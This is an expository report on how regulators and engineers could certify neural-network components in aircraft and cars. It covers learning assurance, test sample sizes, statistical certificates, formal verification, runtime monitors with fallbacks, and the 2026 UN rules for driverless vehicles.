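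A driving test also relies on assumptions about human candidates. It may last less than an hour and include no one pushing a bicycle across a dark road, but the examiner assumes that anyone who can see well enough to pass would recognise such a person, because nearly all people can. A network that passes the same test may lack that ability, because its skills don't come in the combinations that people expect.

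Human errors are also more independent. Suppose each of a million drivers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misjudging an unusual junction. About 1,000 of them will misjudge it. If a million cars instead run the same network, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the network misjudges the junction, the expected number of cars that misjudge it is also 1,000, but the actual number will be either zero or a million. A regulator that is more averse to one large accident than to many small ones, as HSE is, has reason to demand stronger evidence about the network.

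Identical copies also have advantages. Correcting the network corrects every car, while an instructor has to teach each driver separately. Experience from the whole fleet is also evidence about a single design. Human errors aren't fully independent either, since a badly marked junction can mislead thousands of drivers in the same way. The comparison with people therefore doesn't justify banning learned components, though it does show that a human-style examination would provide too little evidence to approve one.

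### Large conventional programs

Another reply is that nobody can foresee everything a large conventional program will do either. Such programs can have millions of lines, and testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. If regulators accept this uncertainty in an airliner's software, objecting to it in a neural network may seem inconsistent.

Neural networks differ from conventional aviation software partly in degree. Aviation developers avoid programming techniques that make a program's behaviour hard to bound, and they can explain why each line is there. A network's developers can't explain why each of its numbers has the value it does, or vet those numbers one by one to keep the network's behaviour easy to bound.

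Failures are also harder to diagnose and fix in a learned component. Investigators of the Therac-25 could identify the faulty code and the treatments it endangered. A developer whose network misses a pedestrian can add similar images and retrain it, but can't identify which numbers in the network caused the mistake or be sure that retraining left its other answers unchanged. Goodloe recommends a recorder, like an aircraft's black box, to help engineers find out why a network behaved as it did. This would help after an accident, but it gives an approver little evidence beforehand.

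This advantage of conventional software is real but easy to exaggerate. The Therac-25 investigators traced the fault only after patients had died. A gap in training data is also much like a missing requirement, and Rushby blamed bad requirements for failures of flight software. A developer who never collected images of people pushing bicycles at night has made the same kind of mistake as the engineers whose definition of touchdown failed on a wet runway in Warsaw. But after that accident, engineers could read the definition and see what was wrong with it.

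## Collecting evidence for a learned component

Even if developers can't define a pedestrian in pixels, they can show a regulator where the training images came from, what conditions they cover and how often the trained network makes mistakes. Aviation authorities are developing a procedure for collecting this evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs, calls it *learning assurance*. Developers check the data and training for mistakes, much as existing guidelines make them check code.

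EASA set out its objectives in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), and cautioned that they were not yet definitive. A Level 1 system assists a person, and a Level 2 system can act by itself under a person's oversight. The paper does not cover Level 3 systems, which work with little or no human intervention.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) illustrates the whole procedure with an aircraft emergency braking system. While the aircraft taxis, a neural network searches images from a forward-facing camera for the "No Entry" signs that mark restricted parts of an airport. If the aircraft gets too close to a sign, the system warns the crew.

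### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw the development of aircraft software as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA's diagram for a learned component is a W, because developers verify the model twice, first on the computers where they trained it and again after converting it for the aircraft's hardware.

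The first step is to define the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the component is meant to work. For the sign detector, these might include day and night, rain up to a certain intensity, taxi speeds up to 30 knots and a range of viewing angles. The ODD partly replaces the missing specification, because an engineer can list the conditions in which the detector has to find a sign, and a reviewer can notice that snow is not on the list.

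Engineers cannot easily tell when such a list is detailed enough. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) describes a method for writing an ODD and a trial of it on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks. The resulting ODD was more detailed than others for the same use. Engineers can therefore describe the same problem at quite different levels of detail, and each description leads to a different set of test images.

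Next, before collecting images, the developers write the data requirements, which cover the sources they will accept, how people will label the images, who will check the labels and how many images each condition needs. They also set aside test images that they will not use in training. If they retrain the detector to correct its mistakes on those images, the images have become part of the training, and the developers need new ones for an unbiased test.

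The developers then have to show that the data is complete and representative. *Complete* means it covers the whole ODD, and *representative* means conditions appear in it about as often as they will in use. If engineers describe the ODD with six features, such as light, rain and the angle of the sign, and divide each into five ranges, the data has to cover 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations.

A representative set may cover the rare combinations badly. Among 30,000 representative images, a condition that occurs once in 10,000 will appear about three times, which is too few to measure how well the detector performs in it. A developer can add 1,000 more images of that condition, but the overall error rate will then no longer predict the error rate in service unless the developer gives the extra images less weight. It makes sense to report both the average over normal use and the result for each dangerous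 condition. Neither will reveal a problem with a feature that nobody thought to list.

During training, the developers record the design of the network, the settings of the learning algorithm and the exact version of the data, so that others can repeat the work. Then they measure *generalisation*, which is how well the model performs on images it was not trained on. A model that finds 99% of the signs in its training images but only 80% of those in new ones has partly memorised its examples.

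The developers also test robustness, for instance on images that are slightly too dark or taken through a dirty lens. Pai argues that a model which fails on such images usually has a badly defined ODD, because its developers should have listed dirt and darkness among the operating conditions. Aviation guidelines already treat fragility in conventional software as a sign of inadequate requirements.

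The second half of the W concerns the hardware. Engineers train networks on powerful computers and often shrink them to fit an aircraft, for example by storing each trained number with fewer digits. A sign that scored just above the detection threshold may then score just below it. The aircraft's processor must also be fast enough for the detector to report the sign before the aircraft passes it. Test results from the training computer therefore don't establish how the installed detector will behave.

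EASA would scale all this work to the risk. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, explains that an AI tool may need no approval of its own if somebody independently checks everything it produces. For riskier uses, the agency wants developers to explain how they will detect worsening performance after release and whether the role they have given the human is realistic. It does not consider simply placing a person "in the loop" to be enough.

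As with DO-178C, nobody has shown how much safety each step of learning assurance adds. Christensen (2025) reports in *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* that other researchers accept the general process but regard some of EASA's objectives as impossible to verify and others as verifiable only by experiment. Completeness may be impossible to verify, because a developer can count the images in the listed conditions but not the conditions missing from the list.

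Unlike DO-178C, the new procedure may include failure probabilities for learned components. Pai expects authorities to require them and to tie them to the targets in the aircraft's safety analysis. This is possible because learned components make mistakes often enough for testers to count them. If a detector misses one image in ten, testers can measure that rate in an afternoon.

### How many images are enough

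The formula for a failure-free test applies to inputs as well as to hours. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs, testers need about 30,000 independent inputs without a failure. For 1 in 10 million, they need about 30 million. If the model fails once during the test, testers need about 47,000 inputs to show the 1 in 10,000 rate.

These numbers refer to independent tests, and successive video frames are not independent. A detector blinded by low sun may stay blind until the aircraft turns. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second will record 30,000 of them in 17 minutes, but that video might contain only a few dozen independent tests.

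It is safer to count each approach to a sign as one sample. An aircraft that passes ten signs a day would then need about eight years to collect 30,000 samples, and over 8,000 years to collect 30 million. A thousand aircraft could collect 30 million in about eight years if their samples were independent, but aircraft that use the same airport in the same fog are also repeating much the same test. Developers can create more samples in a simulator, but they must then show that the network makes errors on simulated signs about as often as on real ones.

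### From a safety target to an error rate

Pai used the braking system to show how engineers can get from a target for an aircraft to a requirement for a neural network. The analysis covers the warning to the crew and leaves out automatic braking. Pilots are still supposed to see the signs for themselves, so a faulty warning counts as a minor failure condition, which may occur once in 1,000 flight hours. The derivation then goes as follows:

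1. A fault tree divides the permitted failures among the parts of the system. The learned component may miss a sign on 4 flights in 10,000.
2. An average flight passes two signs, so the analysts halve this figure. The target becomes 2 in 10,000, or 1 in 5,000, each time the aircraft taxis.
3. The detector gets 12 images in which to find a sign. At 30 knots, an aircraft travels about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes. If the camera can detect a sign from 85 metres away, that leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the detector.
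4. The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more.

If the network misses each image with probability *p*, and the misses are independent, the probability of missing the sign is:

Σ (from *i* = 7 to 12) C(12, *i*) × *pⁱ* × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ

Here C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result is 1 in 5,000 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai set the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, which gives about 1 in 20,000.

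A network that misses one image in ten can thus meet a target of one missed sign in 5,000, at least on paper. Pai also worked out how many images are needed to check the network. The measured miss rate has to be close enough to the true one that a network measured at 10% is very unlikely to be above 12.4%. Pai allowed an error of half that gap, 0.012, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the error is larger. A general statistical bound, Hoeffding's inequality, then gives:

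*n* ≥ ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393

The bound is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution of errors. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of images needed.

The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent from one image to the next. Suppose low sun hides the sign throughout one approach in ten, and the detector is perfect the rest of the time. It misses one image in ten, which satisfies the requirement for single images, but it also misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target. The assumption becomes more misleading as targets get stricter. According to the formula, with the same 12 images, a network could miss nearly 4% of images and still meet a target of one missed sign in 10 million.

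Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. The paper allows engineers to assume independence when setting the requirements, but not when showing that a detector meets them. For that, they must test the detector on real sequences of images, against the target for whole signs as well as the one for single images. This is a fair answer, but it means that showing the detector is good enough depends mostly on the whole-sign test. By the failure-free formula, that test needs about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign, which are much harder to collect than 26,393 separate pictures.

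Other choices in the derivation also affect the requirements. An earlier study of the same system, by Dmitriev and colleagues, used a different probability formula and allowed the network to miss 19% of images if it found the sign in 5 of the 12. By Pai's formula, such a detector would miss signs about twice as often as the target allows. Pai also left out false alarms, and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

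Testing is practical in this example largely because the failure is minor. If the system braked by itself and a mistake could cause a serious accident, the permitted failure rate might fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and the number of failure-free approaches required would rise by the same factor. Engineers would then have to give the network less responsibility or find evidence other than test images.

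### A statistical certificate

Levy and Perl (2026) propose in *Bounding the Black Box* that regulators certify learned components by sampling. They object that AI laws require acceptable risk without giving a number or a way to check it. Under their proposal, an authority would first publicly set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of input variations that the certificate will cover. A tester would then estimate the failure rate and issue a certificate if the upper bound on that rate is below the limit.

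The tester doesn't need to see inside the network. For a pedestrian detector, the method works like this:

1. The tester picks pictures of pedestrians that the network already classifies correctly.
2. A program makes many altered copies of each picture, within the agreed range. It might add glare, scratches on the lens or electronic noise.
3. For each copy, the program records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer.
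4. If these scores follow a bell curve, the tester uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would win. If they do not, the tester first tries a mathematical transformation that may turn them into one.
5. The tester averages the results over all the pictures and adds a margin for sampling error.

The bell curve lets the tester estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in the sample. Researchers checked the method on small collision-avoidance networks whose exact answers they could calculate. Its estimates were within 1% of those answers and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours.

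Levy and Perl want to use the method for a car's automatic braking system, with aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. They describe how this would work but did not certify a real system. The limit looks out of reach because they take the sampling margin from the same inequality that Pai used. With that inequality, showing a failure probability of one in a billion at 99% confidence requires more than two billion billion pictures, which would take over 70 years to test at a billion pictures a second. The method also gives a probability of failure per picture, not the rate per hour that the limit uses.

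Assuming a bell curve is also a problem at such low rates. One in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the middle of the curve, and we can learn almost nothing about its shape that far out from a few thousand samples. When researchers tried the method on language models with random typing errors in the text, the scores often failed the test for a bell curve. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth, which is good enough for many purposes, but that margin is over a million times larger than one in a billion.

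The certificate also applies only to the agreed range of inputs. It doesn't cover unsimulated weather, kinds of object missing from the sample, gradual changes in the road environment or deliberate attacks. Levy and Perl acknowledge these limits and rely on a separate runtime monitor to detect when a car leaves the certified range. They also warn that a badly chosen range could produce a certificate for the wrong thing, and that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

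The first step also leaves out pictures that the network gets wrong, so the certificate measures only how stable the correct answers are. A network that fails to recognise anyone pushing a bicycle could still pass, because those pictures would never enter the calculation. A regulator would need a separate test of ordinary accuracy, which would require the sample sizes already described.

The proposal's best feature is that it makes the authority state a number in advance. Anyone can then repeat the test and show if a certificate is wrong, which is much harder with documents about the development process. The method could provide useful evidence about glare and noise when the limit is modest, such as one failure in 1,000 altered images.

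### Proving what a network will do

Researchers have proved properties of a few networks for every input in a stated range. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of encounters and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes. This was too large for many aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table.

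Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs one of five pieces of advice: no action needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Every input has a physical meaning, so engineers could write a specification. For example, they could require that the network never advise "no action needed" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

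In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published a method for checking such statements. Their program searches for a counterexample, an input within the stated range for which the network gives forbidden advice. Showing that none exists proves the property for infinitely many inputs, including ones that no tester would try.

The search is possible because each neuron in these networks passes on its total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Once the program assumes which neurons pass on their totals, the network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve easily. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which gives 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. The program avoids trying them all by ruling out large groups at once.

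Katz and colleagues proved the property about approaching aircraft for the 42 networks on which they tested it, and found a counterexample to another property in one network. They had also expected that "no action needed" would never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower, but 35 networks broke this rule. They later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice instead of changing it, so the problem was with the property they had chosen to check.

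Even a correct proof doesn't show that the aircraft's sensors measured the distance properly or that the original table gave good advice. It may also assume exact arithmetic, while the aircraft's computer rounds its results, so the second verification in EASA's W-shaped process is still necessary.

Levy and Perl put the method's practical limit at a few thousand neurons and note that, in the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with network size. When researchers tried to calculate exact failure rates for networks slightly larger than those in ACAS Xu, the program had not finished after 24 hours. Newer tools can handle larger networks when the claim is narrower, such as robustness to small changes in a single photograph, whereas the proofs for ACAS Xu cover whole classes of encounter.

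Formal proof is thus most useful where a learned component replaces a calculation that engineers already understood. Faster computers and better software may eventually make it possible to analyse networks as large as those in camera-based detectors, but there will still be no specification to prove them against.

### The European rules

EASA is now converting its concept paper into rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in all kinds of aviation. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its replies in September, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the specifications to particular fields. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned to issue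 it in 2026.

The second proposal will probably be harder to write. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for this work, lists 17 sets of European rules that the agency may have to amend, from aircraft design to the licensing of air traffic controllers.

In June 2026 EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. It adds Level 3 systems, including operations in which no person is present, and more techniques, such as *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error instead of from labelled examples. The procedure will be harder to apply to reinforcement learning, because completeness and representativeness are easier to define for a fixed collection of images than for data that a program generates as it learns.

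EASA's rules are also meant to satisfy the EU's AI Act, a general law that imposes duties on "high-risk" systems. The Act covers matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy, but Levy and Perl point out that it gives no acceptable failure rate. The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026 through European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards were late. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates:

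| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

These dates do not directly bind aircraft makers, because the Act obliges the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. The 2026 law extended that obligation to more parts of aviation law and left the existing approval bodies in charge, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. A company that wants to put a neural network in a cockpit will therefore have to watch EASA's progress more closely than the August 2028 deadline.

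### A general framework or case by case

The FAA has moved more cautiously towards general rules. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) favours working within existing aviation requirements and starting with uses where failure would do little harm. It distinguishes systems that developers freeze after training from those that continue to learn in service. The FAA can also write special conditions for a single design if it has a novel feature that existing rules do not cover.

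An authority that works case by case can learn from real products before committing to a rule. It only has to decide whether one company's images are good enough for one sign detector, not what completeness means for every possible system. But other companies may not know what the authority will accept until they have already designed something, and two applicants with similar products could face different demands. Companies know what to expect earlier under EASA's framework, but EASA has to write objectives for systems that nobody has yet certified, and some of those objectives may turn out to be unworkable.

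The contrast is smaller in practice because, until its rules are ready, EASA also applies its guidance project by project, through documents it agrees on with each applicant. The two agencies are also coordinating. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reported in June that their leaders would regularly review routes to certification and flight deck automation.

A shared technical standard could bring EASA and the FAA closer still. The SAE and EUROCAE committee that wrote the 2021 statement of concerns has been drafting one, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. The draft describes a development process for learned components, parallel to EASA's W-shaped process. It was still unpublished in 2025, when Pai, whose work contributed to it, described its progress. If both agencies accept the finished standard, as they accepted DO-178C for conventional software, a manufacturer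 could collect one set of evidence for both, even if the FAA continued to judge each design separately.

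## Limiting what a learned component can do

The sign detector in Pai's example was allowed to miss one image in ten because the pilots were also looking for signs. Engineers can deliberately build in this kind of protection by surrounding an unpredictable learned component with a predictable system. An approver then mainly has to judge the surrounding system.

### A proposal, a check and a fallback

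The best-known arrangement is the *Simplex architecture*, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers safely on critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It combines a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a runtime monitor that decides which of the two is in charge. In a car whose speed is chosen by a neural network, the cycle might run many times a second:

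1. The network proposes a speed.
2. The monitor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle and calculates whether the car could stop in time from that speed.
3. If it could, the car follows the proposal.
4. If it could not, the monitor overrules the network, and a conventional program brakes.
5. The network regains control once the distance is safe again.

The monitor needs a limit that an engineer can write down. If the car travels at speed *v*, the brakes take *t* seconds to respond and then slow the car at a rate *a*, the distance *d* to the obstacle must satisfy:

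*d* ≥ *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*)

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour) needs 50 metres to stop if it starts braking after half a second and slows at 5 metres per second squared. For a drug pump, the limit could be a maximum dose per hour, and for a drone, it could be a boundary on a map.

This arrangement could also make retraining easier. If the safety case depends only on the monitor and the fallback, developers can replace the network without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this "separation", but warns that a common way of certifying such systems breaks the conditions it depends on.

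The fallback also restricts what the network may do. If a wet road halves the braking rate, the car needs 90 metres to stop instead of 50. A car that can't tell wet roads from dry ones must always leave 90 metres, however well the network drives. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes an attempt to relax this restriction for mobile robots. The system works out the states from which a fallback can certainly recover in the current conditions, and it can choose between several fallbacks. It stayed safe when the researchers injected faults and when it used a controller trained by imitation.

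Engineers have used the Simplex pattern in flight control and spacecraft. But Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) found that the aviation literature gives relatively little guidance on how a system's architecture affects the work of showing that it is safe.

### Multiplying the errors

Suppose that a model makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 demands, and the monitor misses 1% of those errors. The system then fails at a rate of:

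(1 / 1,000) × 0.01 = 1 / 100,000

The monitor has made the system a hundred times safer without any change to the model. But the multiplication assumes that the monitor is as good at catching one error as another. Suppose instead that 5% of the errors happen in fog that also blinds the monitor. It misses all of those and 1% of the rest:

(1 / 1,000) × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 6 / 100,000

The result is six times worse because of a common-cause failure. Improving the monitor in clear weather would hardly help, since even perfect performance there would leave 5 failures in 100,000. The designer would do better to keep the machine out of fog or give the monitor a sensor that works in it.

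A monitor doesn't necessarily reduce testing either. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of errors, testers need to see it catch about 300 independent errors without missing any. At one error per 1,000 demands, that would take 300,000 demands, as many as they would need to test the whole system directly. They save effort only if they can prove that the monitor works or can provoke errors, and provoked errors cover only the causes that the testers thought of.

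False alarms create risk too. Suppose the monitor also rejects 1% of the model's good proposals. In 100,000 demands, it will stop 99 real errors and raise 999 false alarms, so the fallback will be used 1,098 times. The fallback can cause accidents, for instance when a car brakes suddenly and the car behind hits it. If it causes one in every 1,000 uses, it will cause about one accident in total. That is about as many failures as the monitor lets through, so the total risk roughly doubles. False alarms can also lead people to weaken the protection, as Uber's engineers did when they delayed the brakes by a second.

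### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

A monitor can also check whether the component is working in conditions it was built for. An input can be outside the operational design domain (ODD) or just unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese traffic sign, which is outside the ODD of a car developed for Europe. A European sign half covered in snow might be inside the ODD but missing from the training images. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the ODD's boundary from data and using it to warn that a system is about to leave the ODD.

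Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a small neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

- The *ODD monitor* compares the aircraft's position and attitude with written limits, such as a maximum roll of 10 degrees.
- The *unfamiliar-input monitor* measures four properties of each image, including its brightness and the number of edges, and rejects images that are extreme compared with the training images.
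- The *model monitor* reads numbers from inside the network and rejects a detection if they differ from those that accompanied correct detections in training.

The researchers used 2,212 synthetic images of runways that the network had not seen before. By their strict standard for locating the runway, the network was wrong on about 20% of them. The first three columns give the results per 1,000 images, and the last follows from them:

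| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar input | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| Model | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught 97 errors, nearly half of the total, but largely because they rejected so many images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 82. The comparison slightly understates the ODD monitor's performance, because that monitor is supposed to reject an aircraft outside the limits even if the network finds the runway. The researchers chose simple monitors to illustrate the principle, but they concluded that monitors like these reject too many images for safety-critical use.

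On images degraded by heavy fog, the network's error rate rose to 29%, and the model monitor missed 73% of the errors. Under the strongest electronic noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor caught only about one error in 17. The monitor relies on the network's internal numbers, so whatever disturbs the network can disturb the monitor too. Developers who retrain the network will probably also have to rebuild the monitor, which removes much of the advantage of keeping the two separate.

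The unfamiliar-input monitor caught 96% of the errors in heavy fog, but it rejected about 95% of all the foggy images. In effect it switched the detector off, which is sensible if the crew has another way to find the runway. In light fog it caught only 37% of the errors.

### Estimating performance in the current situation

A machine could respond less abruptly if it had an estimate of how well its learned component was likely to perform in current conditions. A car might slow down in rain, for instance, and not drive itself in fog. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the ODD into situations, such as a rainy night, and keeps a separate estimate for each. It updates the estimates as evidence arrives, for example from *shadow mode*, in which the component runs in a real vehicle without controlling it.

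They tried this with a detector on a large collection of driving images, counting how many of the people in them it found:

| Situation | People in the images | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear day | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rainy night | 375 | 58% |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 22 | 25% |

The detector's poor result in fog barely changes the overall figure, because so few of the people appeared in fog. It found only 5 of those 22 people, or 23%. The method estimates 25% because it starts each situation with the equivalent of one success and one failure, which prevents extreme conclusions from very little data. For example, the images contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. A simple count would put the chance of finding such a truck at zero, but the method estimated 33%, with a warning that the figure was very uncertain.

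These estimates depend on recognising the situation correctly. When the researchers wrongly counted some of the clear-day results as fog, the estimate for fog rose. In use, that error could lead a car to drive when it shouldn't. The method also treats missing a person far away as no less serious than missing one directly ahead. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that it can't account for conditions that nobody listed.

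*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a program that calculates a confidence score while the vehicle is moving. The program combines readings of weather, light and speed with estimates of how complete the training data was and how uncertain the network is. Experts supply many of the initial probabilities, which developers can later revise using simulations. The paper demonstrates the score on a simulated self-parking car but does not report its accuracy. An approver would need to know how often a missed pedestrian follows a low score and how often one follows a high score.

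### Where there is nothing to check or nowhere safe to go

These limits work best on components that control something. Goodloe points out that a monitor can check whether a learned autopilot stays inside a boundary on a map, but not whether a classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat. A monitor for a pedestrian detector would need a definition of a pedestrian, which engineers lack.

Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by checking the machine's movement instead of the label. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes existing methods for automated driving that test whether a planned manoeuvre risks a collision, leaves the road or makes the fallback impossible. In Tempe, such a monitor would not have needed to classify Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian or a bicyclist, but it would still have had to detect her and predict that she would keep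 walking.

The monitor also needs a separate source of measurements. If it gets the distance to an obstacle from the network it is checking, it will miss every obstacle that the network misses. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore favours different algorithms or sensors over copies of the same one, and applies the Simplex pattern to perception itself. A laser scanner may detect a solid object without recognising it, which is enough for braking but less useful for reading a stop sign or deciding whether a child at the kerb is about to run.

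Some machines have no safe state for the fallback to reach. A car can usually stop, although stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its fallback has to keep it flying and land it. A pump may harm a patient by delivering nothing as well as by delivering too much. In such cases the fallback has to do much of the learned component's job, and if engineers could build a simple, verified program that did that job well, they would have less need for the learned component.

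### The human supervisor

Many designs use a person as the fallback. An approver can ask the same questions about a driver as about a braking program, starting with how long the driver takes to respond. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles about cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then signal the driver to take over. It measures takeover time from that signal to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

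One analysis in the review, covering 520 cases, found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 85 metres in 2.72 seconds and more than 600 metres in the longest study average. Some drivers are much slower than average, so a car that allows just enough time for the average driver will give many others too little. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in dense traffic, where they had less room for delay. Takeovers that four manufacturers recorded averaged 1.14 seconds, so simulator results may not apply directly to the road.

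Warning drivers earlier doesn't solve the problem, because they may take an early request to take over for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues found that takeovers improve when drivers have somewhat more time than they need, but get worse when they have far too much. They suggest that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a margin. An approver would then have to judge that prediction too.

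A fast takeover may still be unsafe. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier findings that safety also depends on how well drivers understand the situation and how much else occupies their attention. In real traffic, drivers often have to intervene without a request from the car, so they must notice the problem themselves. The operator in Tempe had to do this too, but was looking at a phone.

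EASA warns that supervisors may also trust a machine too much. This is a problem for designers because a more reliable component gives its supervisor more reason to trust it. Supervisors can trust a machine too little as well, and a pilot who distrusts a correct warning may ignore it.

EASA therefore wants applicants to define a workable role for the person "in the loop", not just include one. The definition should cover how the system alerts the person, how the person can override it and recover, and what training this requires. The role must be realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. In abnormal conditions, the person may share the machine's weaknesses, since fog that hides a runway from a camera may also hide it from the pilot.

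EASA's draft third issue also covers operations in which the person is at a remote station. A remote supervisor depends on a communication link, so the designer has to decide what the machine will do if the link fails when the learned component requires human intervention.

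## Road vehicles: a safety case in place of a pass mark

A driverless taxi depends on learned components to detect what is on the road, usually has nobody inside who could take over, and drives among people who never agreed to the risk. Its maker can't list every way it could fail. In June 2026 governments nevertheless agreed on worldwide rules for approving such cars. Instead of setting a pass mark, the rules require the maker to argue, with evidence, that the car is safe enough, and to keep checking that argument once the car is on the road.

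### The UN rules

The rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) in which the United States, China and Japan take part. The forum adopted two texts on 24 June because countries approve cars in two ways. Countries where manufacturers certify their own cars, such as the United States, can use the *Global Technical Regulation*. It has no force in a country until that country writes it into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country may decide it cannot do so and tell the forum why. The parallel *UN Regulation No. 185* is for countries that use type approval and recognise each other's approvals.

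Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July gives them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier expected date, about a month after the vote.

Under both texts, the maker must run a *safety management system*, the procedures by which a company looks for dangers, assigns responsibility and controls changes. The system covers the whole life of the car. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, says that both the company and outsiders must audit the system periodically. The maker then writes a safety case for the driving system, in which it describes the car's operational design domain (ODD) and argues that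 no unreasonable risk remains within that domain.

The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The maker must show that the simulator's results are credible, for instance by repeating some simulated braking tests on a track and comparing the stopping distances. The authority can ask for more tests or run its own.

The rules require the car, in normal traffic, to obey the law, respond to relevant objects and make way for emergency vehicles. In a critical situation, such as a child running into the road, it must try to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. After a failure, or at the edge of its ODD, it may have to bring itself to a *mitigated risk condition*, usually a controlled stop. Some systems can instead hand control to a person, but must first check that the person is awake and correctly seated.

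After release, the maker must monitor the cars, investigate dangerous events and report them to the authorities. Each car also records safety-related data, which the maker must supply in a standard format. In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests (UNECE, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

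### When a risk is unreasonable

The draft global regulation's central requirement is that a driving system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

Car engineers already used the term "unreasonable risk". ISO 26262, their standard for failures in a car's electronics, defines it as a risk that is unacceptable in a certain context according to society's moral ideas. This is close to the ISO/IEC definition of a risk that is not tolerable, and neither definition sets a numerical limit.

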